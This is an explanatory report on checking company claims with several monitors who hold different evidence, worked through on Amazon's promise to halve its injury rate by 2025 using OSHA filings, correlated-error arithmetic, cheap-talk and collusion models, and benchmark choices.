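# Checking company claims with monitors who hold different information

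## Company claims, and who can check them

A company claim is any true-or-false public statement that a company makes about its own conduct, such as how many workers it injured, how much carbon it emitted, or what its products can do. Outsiders can rarely check a claim in full, because most of the evidence is inside the company and management chooses what to publish. Each outsider has only some of the evidence. A regulator holds filed records, a union hears from its members, a large customer inspects its suppliers' factories, and an auditor sees the books. Checking a claim with several monitors means collecting evidence they obtained in different ways, then comparing each piece with the claim and with the other pieces.

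Financial auditing is the most established form of checking company claims. Private monitoring of factory conditions grew quickly from the 1990s. *AI Gatekeepers* (Langenbucher, 2026) describes how audit firms and small specialist companies now sell checks on AI systems too. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, make claims about their computing power, deployments and safety work that are also hard for outsiders to check.

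### What makes a claim testable

When Amazon (2021) launched a workplace health programme called WorkingWell, it announced "the aim of cutting recordable incident rates by 50 percent by 2025", which means halving its injury rate. An aim is neither true nor false when a company announces it, but the company makes a factual claim once it reports how it did. Before anyone can test that claim, five things must be specified, and Amazon specified only some of them in its announcement.

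Checking a claim about workplace safety starts with choosing which injuries to count, because the choice can reverse the answer. A recordable injury is one that needs more than first aid or keeps a worker from the regular job. Recordable injuries include lost-time injuries, where the worker misses work, and light-duty cases, where the worker moves to easier tasks. International Business Times UK's *Amazon Has Deployed Over One Million Robots* (2026) describes a study by Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran, who compared Amazon's robotic warehouses with its conventional ones, partly using records from 2016 to 2019. The robotic sites had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones.

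The announcement doesn't give a baseline year for the halving. In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon put its US recordable rate for 2020 at 6.5 and called that a 25% improvement on 2019, which implies a 2019 rate of about 8.7. Halving the rate therefore means reaching roughly 4.3 from a 2019 baseline, or roughly 3.3 from a 2020 one. The Strategic Organizing Center, an American coalition of labour unions and a persistent critic of Amazon, starts from 2020 in *Failure to Deliver* (2025), as the last full year before the announcement. Amazon now reports progress over six years, which puts the start at 2019.

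The perimeter is the set of sites, people and dates that a claim covers, and for an AI developer it also includes models. Amazon tied its target to a programme it was extending across its US operations, yet its later headline figures are global. Deciding which people a claim covers is harder than deciding which sites. Many of the drivers who deliver Amazon parcels work for small contractors, and the Strategic Organizing Center leaves those contractors out of its analysis. It had to correct its 2023 figures after finding that it had included three contractor sites by mistake. The correction did not change the injury rates, but it shows how easily even a monitor who is paying attention to the perimeter can get it wrong.

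The claim also needs a clear period, because "by 2025" could mean the rate over the whole of 2025 or the rate at the start of that year. Nobody can compute a full-year rate until the year is over, so in May 2025 the coalition, with data only up to 2024, could say only that Amazon was not realistically on track.

A company can halve its own rate whatever happens at other companies, but a comparison group still matters because a fall means less if everybody's rate fell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third consecutive yearly decline across American private employers. The same Amazon announcement also states an ambition to be "Earth's Safest Place to Work", which can only be judged against other employers.

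With these points left open, a reader can reach almost any verdict. In its reporting on 2025, Amazon said its global recordable rate had improved by 43% over six years, which is short of half, and its global lost-time rate by 70%, which is well over half. The 2021 wording does favour the recordable rate, but someone who had only the lost-time figure would not know that.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

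A verifier, or monitor, is anyone outside the company's management who gathers evidence on whether a claim is true. An information source is where the evidence comes from: filed records, workers, instruments, business partners, or internal systems. Several verifiers can draw on one source. For example, the Strategic Organizing Center obtained Amazon's injury records from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, and gave its analysis to the Washington Post. The newspaper then ran its own analysis and reached similar conclusions, as Greene and Alcantara explain in *Amazon warehouse workers suffer serious injuries at higher rates than other firms*. Because both verifiers used the same source, the Post's analysis was a good check on the center's arithmetic but could not show whether Amazon had recorded the injuries properly.

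Verifiers also differ in who employs them. The most useful terms for this difference come from the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body. Its study of how people outside government check factory conditions, *Monitoring International Labor Standards* (2004), used "internal monitoring" for checks by brands and retailers, "external monitoring" for checks by third-party organisations, and "verification" for independent evaluations "not paid for by those being monitored". The Council warned that people in the field disputed these terms.

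Its definition of external monitoring leaves out who pays. The National Research Council's *Monitoring International Labor Standards* (2003), a workshop summary from the year before, includes this detail. In it, Dara O'Rourke of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology distinguished firms' hiring of an outside party to audit and certify factories from verification by organisations that neither the company nor the factory pays directly. So an auditor hired by the company is a verifier in the broad sense, but the auditor's work is external monitoring, not "verification" as the Council defined it.

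The Council also counted inspections of contractors' factories by Nike's staff as "internal" monitoring, although Nike did not own the factories. To the factories' managers, Nike was a powerful outsider that scored its contractors, often gave the better ones more lucrative orders, and cancelled a handful of contracts over poor performance.

An unpaid verifier may have less access than a hired one. O'Rourke told the workshop that monitors without close ties to a factory's owners may struggle to get in, and that some factories keep two or three sets of books. A hired auditor gets in, but on the client's terms. Hsin and Lim (2025), in *Intermediaries*, stress that the auditors, consultants and ratings firms who check supply chains act on behalf of the companies that have to comply, and they list conflicts of interest, unreliable data and audit fraud among the results. Langenbucher sets out the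 classic reply, that an auditor with many clients has more to lose from a ruined reputation than it can gain by pleasing one of them. That reasoning weakens when one client's fees grow large, or when the market cannot tell afterwards that the auditor failed.

One way around the dilemma is to check the company's auditors. The US Department of Labor's *What Should Verifiers Do?* recommends that an independent verifier accompany these auditors, test whether their data are reliable, and watch some audits unannounced. It also treats unions and workers as "independent monitors", because they may know of problems that auditors miss.

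### What each verifier can see and compel

The table shows what is typical. Individual arrangements vary, most of all for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators working within an AI developer with access to some of its internal systems and staff.

| Verifier | Can see | Cannot see | Who pays | Can compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour coalitions | Public filings; what workers tell them | Internal records that nobody files or leaks; sites where they have no contacts | Mostly their member unions | Nothing directly; they can file complaints and bargain |
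| Commissioned auditors | Books, sites and staff that the client opens to them | What the client hides or leaves out of the assignment | Usually the company under audit, or its customer | Mainly what the contract allows; they can refuse to certify |
| Regulators | Mandatory filings; the sites they inspect | Events that employers never record; most sites on most days | The public | Filings, entry and penalties, within their legal powers |
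| Measuring institutes | What instruments or tests pick up from outside | The reasons behind a reading; internal records | Governments, donors or customers | Normally nothing |
| Business partners | Their own orders, deliveries and invoices; a supplier's sites, if the contract says so | The company's dealings with everyone else | Themselves | What the contract grants; they can take their business away |
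| Journalists | Public records, leaked documents, interviews | What their sources do not know or will not share | Their news organisation | Nothing from the company; some government records, under disclosure laws |
| Embedded assessors | Some internal systems, documents and staff | Anything outside the agreed access | The developer or an outside funder | What the agreement provides |

Two of these columns conflict for labour coalitions. The Strategic Organizing Center is a coalition of national unions that represents more than 2.3 million workers, according to its health and safety director's testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee (Frumin, 2022). Its members owe nothing to Amazon's management, but they have a stake in the outcome, and the coalition's 2025 analysis concludes by urging Amazon workers to unionise. Readers should therefore want its calculations in a form that others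 can repeat, which is possible with the public OSHA data.

Regulators have the strongest powers in the table but often too few people to use them. Common Dreams' *'Death on the Job' Report Details Workplace Safety Decline Under Trump* (2026) quotes the AFL-CIO, a union federation, as saying that over 35 years the number of workplaces OSHA covers rose by 85% while its number of inspectors fell by 16%, to a new low. The AFL-CIO has campaigned for more inspectors, so it has an interest in these figures. Official investigators can also lack full data. Associated Press' *Amazon Prime Day is a major cause of injuries for warehouse workers* (2024) reports that a Senate committee investigating injuries at Amazon used data from 2019 and 2020 because, its chairman's office said, those were the years Amazon supplied.

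A verifier who has relevant information but no power to compel a company may need the help of one with legal powers. Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* describes how union members at a New York warehouse accused Amazon of ignoring state safety laws and won a state investigation.

### Checking a claim at another level

This report uses the working label "cross-scale verification" for testing a claim made at one level against evidence gathered at another. A verifier might test a claim about a whole company against evidence from one worker, one site, the industry or a power grid. To do this, the verifier works out what the claim implies at the other level and checks whether it holds there.

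The Strategic Organizing Center calculated that Amazon's overall US injury rate fell by 7.4% between 2023 and 2024, but that the rate rose at 396 of the 1,026 facilities with data for both years. The coalition called the facility figures inconsistent with Amazon's description of its strategy as effective "across" its operations.

This is a discrepancy, meaning a difference between a claim and the evidence, or between two bodies of evidence, that needs explaining. It need not mean anyone lied. An average can fall while many of the figures in it rise, some of them by chance. Amazon's 39,062 recorded cases in 2024, spread over 1,172 facilities, come to about 33 per facility. If injuries occur independently, a count of that size varies by about a sixth from chance alone. Even if the real risk had dropped by 7.4% everywhere, more than a third of average-sized sites would still have shown an increase,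 which is close to what the coalition found. But counts at larger sites vary proportionally less, and the 396 sites employed 38% of the workers, so chance may not explain all of the increases. Several more years of data for the same sites would help distinguish those that had bad luck from those that are getting worse.

### Right figure, right measure, fair comparison

Arguments about company claims tend to mix up three questions: whether the figure is right, whether it measures what the claim says, and whether the comparison is fair. The dispute over injuries at Amazon involves all three, and the answers differ.

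For 2022 the coalition calculated 6.9 injuries per 100 workers, and Associated Press (2023) noted that Amazon's own report gave the same rate for its warehouses. Both figures are based on Amazon's records, so neither can include an injury that was never recorded. The Senate committee later alleged that Amazon had a practice of not sending hurt workers to outside doctors, which could keep injuries off the record. Amazon denied under-reporting, and its spokesperson said that a six-month OSHA investigation had found "no intentional, willful, or systemic errors".

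An accurate figure can still be the wrong measure for a company's claim. According to The Nation (2024), Amazon highlighted improvements in its lost-time rate in a safety report but did not address its light-duty rate, which the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, put at 5.1 per 100 employees. Moving an injured packer to a desk job avoids a lost-time case but doesn't reduce the number of injuries. The lost-time rate is therefore good evidence about absence from work but only partial evidence about injuries in general. An Amazon representative responded that the reporting categories are "subjective".

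Amazon's light-duty case rate of 5.1 was almost double the national warehouse average. Without Amazon, that average was 1.6, which makes Amazon's rate more than three times as high. The difference is large because Amazon employed 39% of American warehouse workers in 2024, by the coalition's count, so the national average partly compares Amazon with itself. Amazon objected that its competitors report their injuries under different industry codes. The coalition's 2025 analysis partly addresses this by comparing only the 456 sites that Amazon filed under general warehousing with other employers' sites under the same code. It still leaves out injuries from similar work that competitors file under other codes.

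## What a second source of information adds

Two monitors who share a source, as the Washington Post and the Strategic Organizing Center did, also share its gaps. A second monitor helps only if it catches false claims that the first one misses. How often that happens depends on how good each monitor is and whether the two tend to miss the same claims.

### How many false claims two monitors catch

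Suppose monitor A catches 60% of false claims and monitor B catches 50%. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by A doesn't change the chance of a miss by B, then 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% of false claims get past both. At least one monitor catches the other 80%, which is 20 percentage points more than A catches alone.

In practice the misses are often not independent. Two auditors who both start from the company's incident log will both miss whatever the log leaves out. This is correlated error: two sources are wrong together because they share an origin, a method or an interest. If *a* and *b* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses (0 when they are independent), then

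P(both miss) = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both monitors miss a false claim is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.245, or about 35%, so joint detection falls to about 65%. B still catches half of all false claims, but A has already caught most of those. B catches only about 13% of the false claims that A missed.

*A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* gives the upper limit on how far two tests can overlap. For these two monitors, the limit corresponds to a correlation of about 0.82. At that correlation, A catches everything B catches, so B adds nothing.

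The correlation can also be negative, and a second monitor helps most when it is. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* gives an example from COVID-19. A PCR test detects the virus, while an antibody test detects the body's response, which may take weeks to develop. By then the PCR test is likely to be negative, so each test works best when the other fails. If monitors A and B had no blind spots in common, they could in principle catch every false claim between them.

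Medicine has data on this because doctors often repeat tests and later learn who was ill. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examines data from 1,309 patients who each took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Ten of them had cancer, and the first test caught nine. If the two tests had erred independently, together they should have caught 99% of cancers. But the second test also missed the patient the first had missed, so joint detection stayed at 90%, while the repeat added 48 false alarms to the original 129. Among the patients with cancer, the correlation between the two tests' results was 0.67. That estimate is very uncertain because it rests on only ten cancers, but the result is what one would expect from using the same method twice.

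### What false alarms do to the answer

Monitors also object to claims that are true. Suppose A and B each wrongly object to 5% of true claims, independently, and that 10% of all claims are false. A reader who hears an objection wants to know how likely the claim is to be false, and Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(false | objection) = P(objection | false) × P(false) ÷ P(objection)

Under an "either objects" rule, the monitors flag 80% of false claims and 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of true ones. The probability that a flagged claim is false is then 0.8 × 0.1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.0975 × 0.9), or about 48%. Under a "both object" rule, they flag 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of false claims and 0.05² = 0.25% of true ones, so the probability is about 93%. The table applies the rules to 1,000 claims, of which 100 are false. The last two rows assume a correlation of 0.6 between the monitors' misses and between their false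 alarms.

| Rule | False claims caught | True claims flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 60 | 45 | 57% |
| B alone | 50 | 45 | 53% |
| Either objects, independent errors | 80 | 88 | 48% |
| Both object, independent errors | 30 | 2 | 93% |
| Either objects, correlated errors | 65 | 62 | 51% |
| Both object, correlated errors | 45 | 28 | 62% |

An "either objects" rule suits a decision about where to look next, since following up a false alarm may take only a few hours and missing a false claim may do much more harm. A public accusation or a fine needs something closer to the "both object" rule, even though that rule lets 70 of the 100 false claims through. Disagreement between the monitors is also evidence, because when exactly one of two independent monitors objects, the claim is false about 37% of the time, compared with 10% before either monitor checked.

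Correlation weakens the "both object" rule most. Two monitors who read the same faulty spreadsheet will easily make the same mistake, which independent monitors would hardly ever do. People who treat two objections as near proof are relying on the monitors being independent. Correlation lowers the share of joint objections that are right from 93% to 62%, even though neither monitor is less accurate.

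These figures also depend on how common false claims are. If only 1% of claims are false, independent monitors who both object are right about 55% of the time, and fewer than 8% of alarms under the "either objects" rule are correct.

The "both object" rule takes less work if B examines only the claims that A has flagged. B then examines about 105 claims instead of 1,000, and the final result is the same. However, as Fanshawe and colleagues point out for medical tests, a poor first test screens out cases that a good second test would have caught.

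### Estimating the overlap

All of this assumes that the error rates and the correlation are known, which they usually aren't. The correlation can't be estimated from each monitor's separate track record. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend trying a range of plausible values when there are no data on both tests together. For monitors A and B, that means planning for joint detection anywhere from 60% to 80%, assuming the correlation isn't negative.

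Another difficulty is that investigators mostly follow up claims that someone objected to. False claims that nobody noticed stay out of the data, so every monitor looks better than it is. The same problem in medicine is called "partial verification", where only patients who test positive get the definitive test.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how many false claims both monitors missed from the number both caught. Suppose investigators confirm 60 false claims that A caught and 50 that B caught, including 30 that both caught. B caught half of A's cases, so B presumably catches half of all false claims, and the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. This assumes that A and B catch false claims independently. If their catches had a correlation of 0.6, they would both catch about 45 of the claims, and the estimate would be 67, a third too low. It is safer to investigate a random sample of the claims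 nobody objected to.

### Figures that have to agree

A second source can be another quantity rather than another person. Some quantities are tied together by arithmetic or physics, so a company that falsifies one has to falsify others too.

An American warehouse with 60 recordable injuries and 2 million hours worked in a year has an injury rate of 6, because the rate counts cases per 200,000 hours, roughly what 100 full-time workers put in over a year. A manager who wants to report a rate of 4 can drop 20 injuries or add a million hours. A million hours is the work of about 500 people, who ought to appear in payroll and tax records. The 20 dropped injuries may still appear in insurance claims and clinic invoices.

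Misreporting is harder still when outsiders already know the totals for each site and each type of injury. In a table with a row for each site and a column for each type, a company that removes ten lost-time cases from one site must add ten cases of another type there to keep the site's total unchanged. It must also add ten lost-time cases at another site, and then remove ten cases of the other type there. The company has to falsify four entries across two sites, and its company-wide figures stay the same.

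Energy and computation constrain each other similarly, because a chip of known efficiency can perform only so many operations on a given amount of electricity.

The constraint is useful only if someone outside the company holds at least one of the figures, because a company that controls all of them can change them consistently. An unrecorded injury also creates no mismatch, unless it left a trace elsewhere, for example at a hospital. And real records never match perfectly. If hours in the safety log normally differ from hours in the payroll by 3%, a company can inflate its hours by 3% and lower its reported injury rate from 6.0 to 5.8 without attracting attention. Mismatches can also be innocent, most often because the two records differ in scope and only one includes temporary workers.

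### Informants who want a particular answer

So far A and B have made honest mistakes. But a union, a supplier or a rival may prefer one answer to another. Economists' models of "cheap talk" examine what a listener can learn from such informants when sending a message has no direct effect on the informant's payoff and the listener can't verify it. An informant who wants the listener to believe a high number will exaggerate, the listener will discount the report, and the informant will expect the discount. As a result, only rough statements such as "high" or "low" carry any information.

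*A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines whether it helps to consult a second expert after the first. Consulting both is never better than consulting one if they are biased in the same direction, but always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. In the latter case, a longer debate in which the first expert can rebut the second may reveal everything the experts know. Roughly, an expert who also wants a high estimate has little reason to correct another's exaggeration, whereas an expert who wants a low one has a reason to do so.

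The result about experts on the same side is easy to apply too broadly. It assumes that both experts know the truth exactly, that the listener knows their biases, and that neither expert can produce evidence. Two union branches at different warehouses are biased in the same direction, but each knows things the other doesn't, and either may have photographs or copies of the injury log, so it can be well worth hearing the second branch too. The model fits better when two spokespeople interpret the same facts.

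Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that a listener who has more than one thing to decide and consults two or more experts can generally learn everything the experts know, however large the conflict of interest. Suppose a regulator has to set one limit on heavy lifting and another on heat. One company has air-conditioned warehouses, and it wants a lax lifting limit but, like the regulator, wants the heat limit set correctly. A second company has robots that do the lifting in hot buildings, so it wants a lax heat limit but the correct lifting limit. The regulator can ask the first company about heat and the second about lifting, and neither gains by lying. When interests don't divide this neatly, the regulator looks for a combination of the two questions on which each expert gains nothing by lying.

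Battaglini's 1999 working version opens with the 1977 debate in the US House of Representatives over the Clean Air Act. Environmental groups supplied evidence on health and said little about jobs, while the car industry argued almost entirely about unemployment. Both sides were biased, but Congress still learned a good deal about both health and jobs.

The theorem relies on strong assumptions. Both experts must observe everything relevant, and the listener must know what each of them wants. If the first company secretly wants a strict heat limit because it would hurt its rival, the regulator has asked the wrong company. The experts' interests also can't lie along a single line, which rules out two experts who are exact opposites on one issue. The working version further assumes that the unknown quantities can take any value, but injury counts can't fall below zero. With such limits, two reports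 may together imply something impossible, and the listener has to guess who lied.

The models are more pessimistic than real life because they assume the listener can't commit in advance to punishing disagreement. Battaglini notes that a threat to choose something bad for everyone whenever the reports differ would make honesty much easier to obtain, but that a rational listener would not carry it out. A law or contract can sometimes make that threat credible, for instance by requiring a costly full inspection whenever two filings disagree.

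### When the monitor and the company collude

Krishna and Morgan's experts act separately. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that led to a well-known 1986 article, examines deals between supervisors and the people they supervise. His central point is that such deals can greatly reduce how much effort supervisors make and how much information they pass on.

In the basic version of this theory, the supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence, which it can hide but can't forge. If exposure would cost the company $1 million, the company will pay up to that much for silence. Whoever relies on the supervisor can prevent the deal by offering a larger reward for reporting. The reward can be smaller if bribery is inefficient. If a dollar spent on secret favours is worth only 60 cents to the supervisor, $600,000 is enough. When nobody can verify the supervisor's reports,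 the theory predicts much worse results, because the supervisor could also invent accusations and demand money to withdraw them.

Few real auditors are rewarded for bad news. The favour they can expect from the company is usually next year's contract, which is legal. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when that incentive changes. A company and an auditor can also make a deal before the auditor has found anything. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, extended Tirole's model to a supervisor who takes payment to stop monitoring. They found that the employer can ignore this danger under some conditions, chiefly when supervision costs little and is likely to turn something up. Checking a company's safety culture or its treatment of contractors meets neither condition. If the auditor never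 looked, a later investigator also has no suppressed finding to discover.

A second monitor makes collusion more expensive, but only if it can see the same evidence as the first. A company that wants to hide a document then has to bribe everyone who holds a copy, whereas one bribe may be enough if the monitors see entirely different things. For detection alone, it is better to have monitors with different blind spots, but some duplication is worth paying for where bribery or dependence is the main worry.

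### Going to look, or waiting for complaints

Monitors also have to decide where to spend their time. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways the US Congress oversees government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, observing in the field and holding hearings (MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes). In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up a system that lets citizens and interest groups watch agencies and report problems. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the second method is often more efficient, so a Congress that holds few inspections has not necessarily given up on oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) still includes the distinction as a framework for choosing between techniques.

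Suppose 100 of a company's 1,000 sites break a safety rule, and inspectors can visit 20 sites a year. If they choose sites at random, they will find about two that break the rule. If workers at 30 of the 100 sites complain and the inspectors go to those sites first, all 20 visits may find a violation.

Complaints have their own correlated error, however. Workers are least likely to complain where managers punish complaints, and those managers may also have the most to hide. Other sites have no union or no one who knows the rule. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) argues that what legislators learn from complaints depends partly on how hard it is to complain and on whether they have reason to believe whoever complains. If complaining takes no effort, an interest group will complain about many things.

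Random visits find fewer violations per trip, but people's fear or silence doesn't affect which sites inspectors choose. They also provide the missing data on sites where no one objected. If inspectors visit 20 randomly chosen quiet sites and find violations at two, their best estimate is that a tenth of quiet sites have violations. With so few visits, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to about 32%. An inspectorate that wants a usable figure therefore has to reserve a fair part of its budget for sites where nothing seems wrong.

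## Amazon's injury rates and the records filed with a regulator

OSHA has too few inspectors to watch more than a thousand Amazon sites, so outsiders learn about injuries there mainly from forms that Amazon fills in itself. In May 2021, Amazon promised to halve its recordable injury rate by 2025. The forms are good enough to test that promise, and Amazon missed the target even by its own figures. Whether the forms include every injury they should is harder to check, and nobody outside Amazon has established that.

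### Three forms and a public database

American employers record injuries on three OSHA forms. Form 300 is a running log of cases, and Form 301 gives the details of a single incident. At the end of the year the employer adds up the log on Form 300A, which lists the site's total cases, how many led to time off or lighter work, and the total hours worked there. As the Strategic Organizing Center explains, every warehouse, delivery, grocery or wholesale site with 20 or more employees must send OSHA a report each year.

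According to Amazon's *Our Safety Performance*, filing closes in March and the figures become public soon afterwards, so the 2023 data came out in April 2024. OSHA originally collected and published only the yearly summaries. In 2023 it also began requiring data on individual cases, and in April 2024 it released an anonymised version. Researchers can now count injuries by week, or check whether a site's cases add up to its summary.

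In compulsory filings, unlike in its own safety report, a company can't leave out a bad site or skip a bad year, and its competitors have to use the same definitions. But the employer still decides what goes on the form, and OSHA's guidance on plausible figures is lenient. A site's hours per employee should not exceed 8,760, the number of hours in a year. A site whose staff average 2,000 hours could report four times its true hours, and so a quarter of its true injury rate, without exceeding that limit. The coalition drops any record that exceeds it.

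### From 39,062 cases to a rate of 6.0

To get one rate for all of Amazon's warehouses and delivery depots, the coalition divides their total cases by their total hours. Averaging the sites' rates would give tiny sites too much weight. For example, a depot with one injury in 20,000 hours has a rate of 10, and a warehouse with 100 injuries in 4 million hours has a rate of 5. The average of the two rates is 7.5, but the combined rate, for 101 injuries in 4.02 million hours, is 5.0.

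The coalition then converts the hours into full-time equivalents of 2,000 hours each. For 2024 the calculation is:

39,062 cases ÷ 649,293 full-time equivalents × 100 = 6.0 per 100

An injury rate based on Amazon's average headcount of 819,757 would be only 4.8 per 100 workers, because many of its workers work less than full-time hours. Anyone comparing two published rates should check that both are based on hours worked.

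The coalition's counts for the five years give these rates per 100 full-time equivalents:

| Year | Full-time equivalents | Recorded cases | All cases per 100 | Lost-time cases per 100 | Light-duty cases per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 420,125 | 27,697 | 6.6 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 2021 | 487,848 | 38,334 | 7.9 | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 2022 | 555,644 | 38,609 | 6.9 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 2023 | 590,481 | 38,347 | 6.5 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
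| 2024 | 649,293 | 39,062 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 4.5 |

The 2024 rate was more than 80% above the coalition's target of 3.3. Injuries rose by 41% between 2020 and 2024, but hours worked rose by 55%, so the rate fell. The coalition says it fell by 10%, but its own counts give just under 9%, so the error is in Amazon's favour.

Amazon's emphasis on lost-time injuries has some support, since that rate fell by more than half. But the light-duty rate rose by about a third, and the two together fell by only 5%. Perhaps fewer injuries were bad enough to keep people at home, or perhaps Amazon got better at finding light work for injured people. The yearly totals are consistent with either explanation.

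### The 2025 result

In 2026, Amazon published its results for 2025, the deadline year. Besides the 43% fall in its global recordable rate since 2019, it gave American results under two industry codes. The rate fell by 39% in general warehousing and 59% in courier and express delivery. In 2025 alone, the two rates fell by 16% and 19%.

These percentages fit those Amazon published a year earlier. It reported then that the rate for American warehousing had fallen 27% over the five years to 2024, and a further fall of 16% brings the total to 39%. The same calculation works for couriers and for the global rate, so there is no sign that Amazon quietly revised its figures for earlier years.

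For the two American codes together, the 2025 rate was about 4.9 to 5.1 if the coalition's 2024 rate of 6.0 fell by 16% to 19%, though a shift of work from one kind of site to the other could change that slightly. This estimate is above both possible targets, 3.3 from the 2020 rate and about 4.3 from the 2019 rate of 8.7. Amazon needed a 28% fall in the final year to reach even the easier target.

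Only the courier sites met the target, and only when measured from 2019. Amazon doesn't mention the halving target in its announcement of the 2025 results. It describes its goal as setting "the benchmark for safety excellence", with no number or date. The coalition has not published a report on the 2025 data, and the Strategic Organizing Center's *Health and Safety at Amazon* still lists the analysis of the 2024 data as its most recent report.

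### Two unusual starting years

Each side measures from an atypical year. Amazon's rate spiked in 2019, so measuring from that year makes later progress look larger. The 2020 rate was unusually low. A Senate committee that later obtained Amazon's internal documents found that the company had relaxed production pressure that year to allow for COVID precautions, and that injuries dropped sharply. With 2020 as the baseline, Amazon would have to halve a rate that the pandemic had already reduced.

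The coalition's choice of 2020 is still the more natural reading, because that was the latest full year when Amazon made the promise. Amazon can answer that 2019 was the last year of normal operations, and that it wants people to judge its safety spending since then. Averaging the two years would be a compromise, with a baseline of about 7.7 and a target of 3.8.

The choice of baseline year affects how far Amazon fell short of its promise. On the estimate above, Amazon cut its American injury rate by 42% to 44% from 2019, a large improvement but somewhat less than it promised. Measured from 2020, the cut was 23% to 26%, about half of what it promised.

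### How a company hides in an average that includes it

Amazon also compares itself with industry averages from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to the coalition, Amazon's report on 2024 used the average for warehouses with more than 1,000 employees (5.4 injuries per 100 workers) rather than the lower average for all warehouses (4.8). The coalition calculated that Amazon accounted for 79% of employment in those large warehouses.

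The effect follows from how an average works. Let *a* be the company's injury rate, *o* the rate at all other employers, and *w* the company's share of the hours worked. The industry average *m* is then

*m* = *wa* + (1 − *w*)*o*

Subtracting both sides from *a* gives

*a* − *m* = (1 − *w*)(*a* − *o*)

The industry average includes Amazon, and a company that employed the whole industry would match the average whatever its injury rate. With *w* at 0.79, the gap between Amazon and the average is only 21% of the gap between Amazon and everyone else. If Amazon's rate is 6.5 and the others' is 3.7, the average is 5.9, so Amazon's rate is 10% above the average but 76% above the others'.

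The coalition's figures for warehouses of all sizes can be used to check this reasoning. In 2024, Amazon had 39% of the employment and 56% of the serious injuries (lost-time and light-duty cases together), so its rate was 1.44 times an average that included it (0.56/0.39). The other employers had 61% of the employment and 44% of the serious injuries, so their rate was 0.72 times the same average. Amazon's rate was therefore about twice theirs, in line with the 5.9 and 3.0 per 100 that the coalition calculated directly.

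How much worse Amazon's injury rate looks depends on the benchmark. The coalition put the total injury rate at Amazon's warehouses at 6.5 in 2023, the same year as the averages Amazon used.

| Benchmark for 2023 | Injuries per 100 | Amazon's rate is higher by |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouses with more than 1,000 employees, Amazon included | 5.4 | 20% |
| All warehouses, Amazon included | 4.8 | 35% |
| Warehouses of other employers | 3.7 | 76% |

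The first two benchmarks come from the Bureau's survey and the third from the filings, so they aren't perfectly comparable. Rearranging the formula is also an unreliable way to estimate the rate at other companies' large warehouses. With an average of 5.4 and an Amazon rate of 6.5, their rate would be only 1.3, which is hard to believe. If Amazon's large sites had a rate of 6.2, the estimate would be 2.4. When a company makes up 79% of a group, an error of 0.1 in its own rate changes the estimate for the rest by almost 0.4. It is safer to remove Amazon's sites from the filings and recalculate.

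Amazon has a reason to compare only large warehouses, since a building with 2,000 workers may run differently from one with 30. The comparison would be fair if it left Amazon out, which the public filings make possible. Including Amazon in the average also makes its progress look smaller, because each time Amazon's rate falls by 1.0, the average for large warehouses falls by 0.79.

The comparison also has a smaller timing problem. The Bureau publishes its averages in November, so Amazon's report on 2024 compared its own figures for that year with industry figures for 2023. When injury rates are falling across the industry, the delay makes Amazon look slightly better than it should.

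### Whose work is comparable

Amazon's main objection is that competitors file similar work under other industry codes, and removing Amazon from the average doesn't answer it. A general warehouse may mostly store pallets. Picking single items by hand for next-day delivery is harder on the body, and a retailer that does this in its own building may file it under retail. If so, the coalition has shown that Amazon's warehouses record more serious injuries than other employers' warehouses, but not that Amazon does the same work more dangerously. Amazon also argues that comparing companies "isn't straightforward", because reporting methods vary and very few companies publish detailed data.

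Amazon's warehouses had a lost-time injury rate of 1.0 in 2024, compared with at least 1.3 at other employers' warehouses. Amazon's combined rate for lost-time and light-duty cases was still nearly double that of the other warehouses, entirely because of its light-duty cases. A big employer can more easily find light work for injured people, which could explain why Amazon has a lower lost-time rate and a higher light-duty rate, but not why its combined rate is so much higher.

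Amazon also changed its own codes, moving 393 sites from general warehousing to couriers and express delivery in its filings for 2021. The Strategic Organizing Center saw no change in the work at those sites. Amazon says its codes reflect the kind of work it does. A depot where people sort parcels for vans may well belong with couriers.

Reclassifying sites can distort a trend, even when the change is justified. If warehouses average 7 and courier depots average 9, moving a group of sites with a rate of 8 from the first category to the second lowers both averages, even if no injuries are prevented. The coalition avoided this by keeping the reclassified sites in its company-wide rates for 2021 and 2022, since a combined total stays the same when a site changes category. Amazon's separate results for warehousing and couriers cover a period that includes the reclassification, and Amazon doesn't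 explain in its announcement whether it recalculated 2019 under the new codes.

### The coalition's stake

The coalition wants Amazon's workers to organise. Its affiliates are the Service Employees International Union, the Communications Workers of America and the United Farm Workers. It runs an online hub where Amazon workers can look up injury data and share stories of successful campaigns. In July 2022 it asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, to hold Amazon's chief executive accountable for misleading shareholders about injuries.

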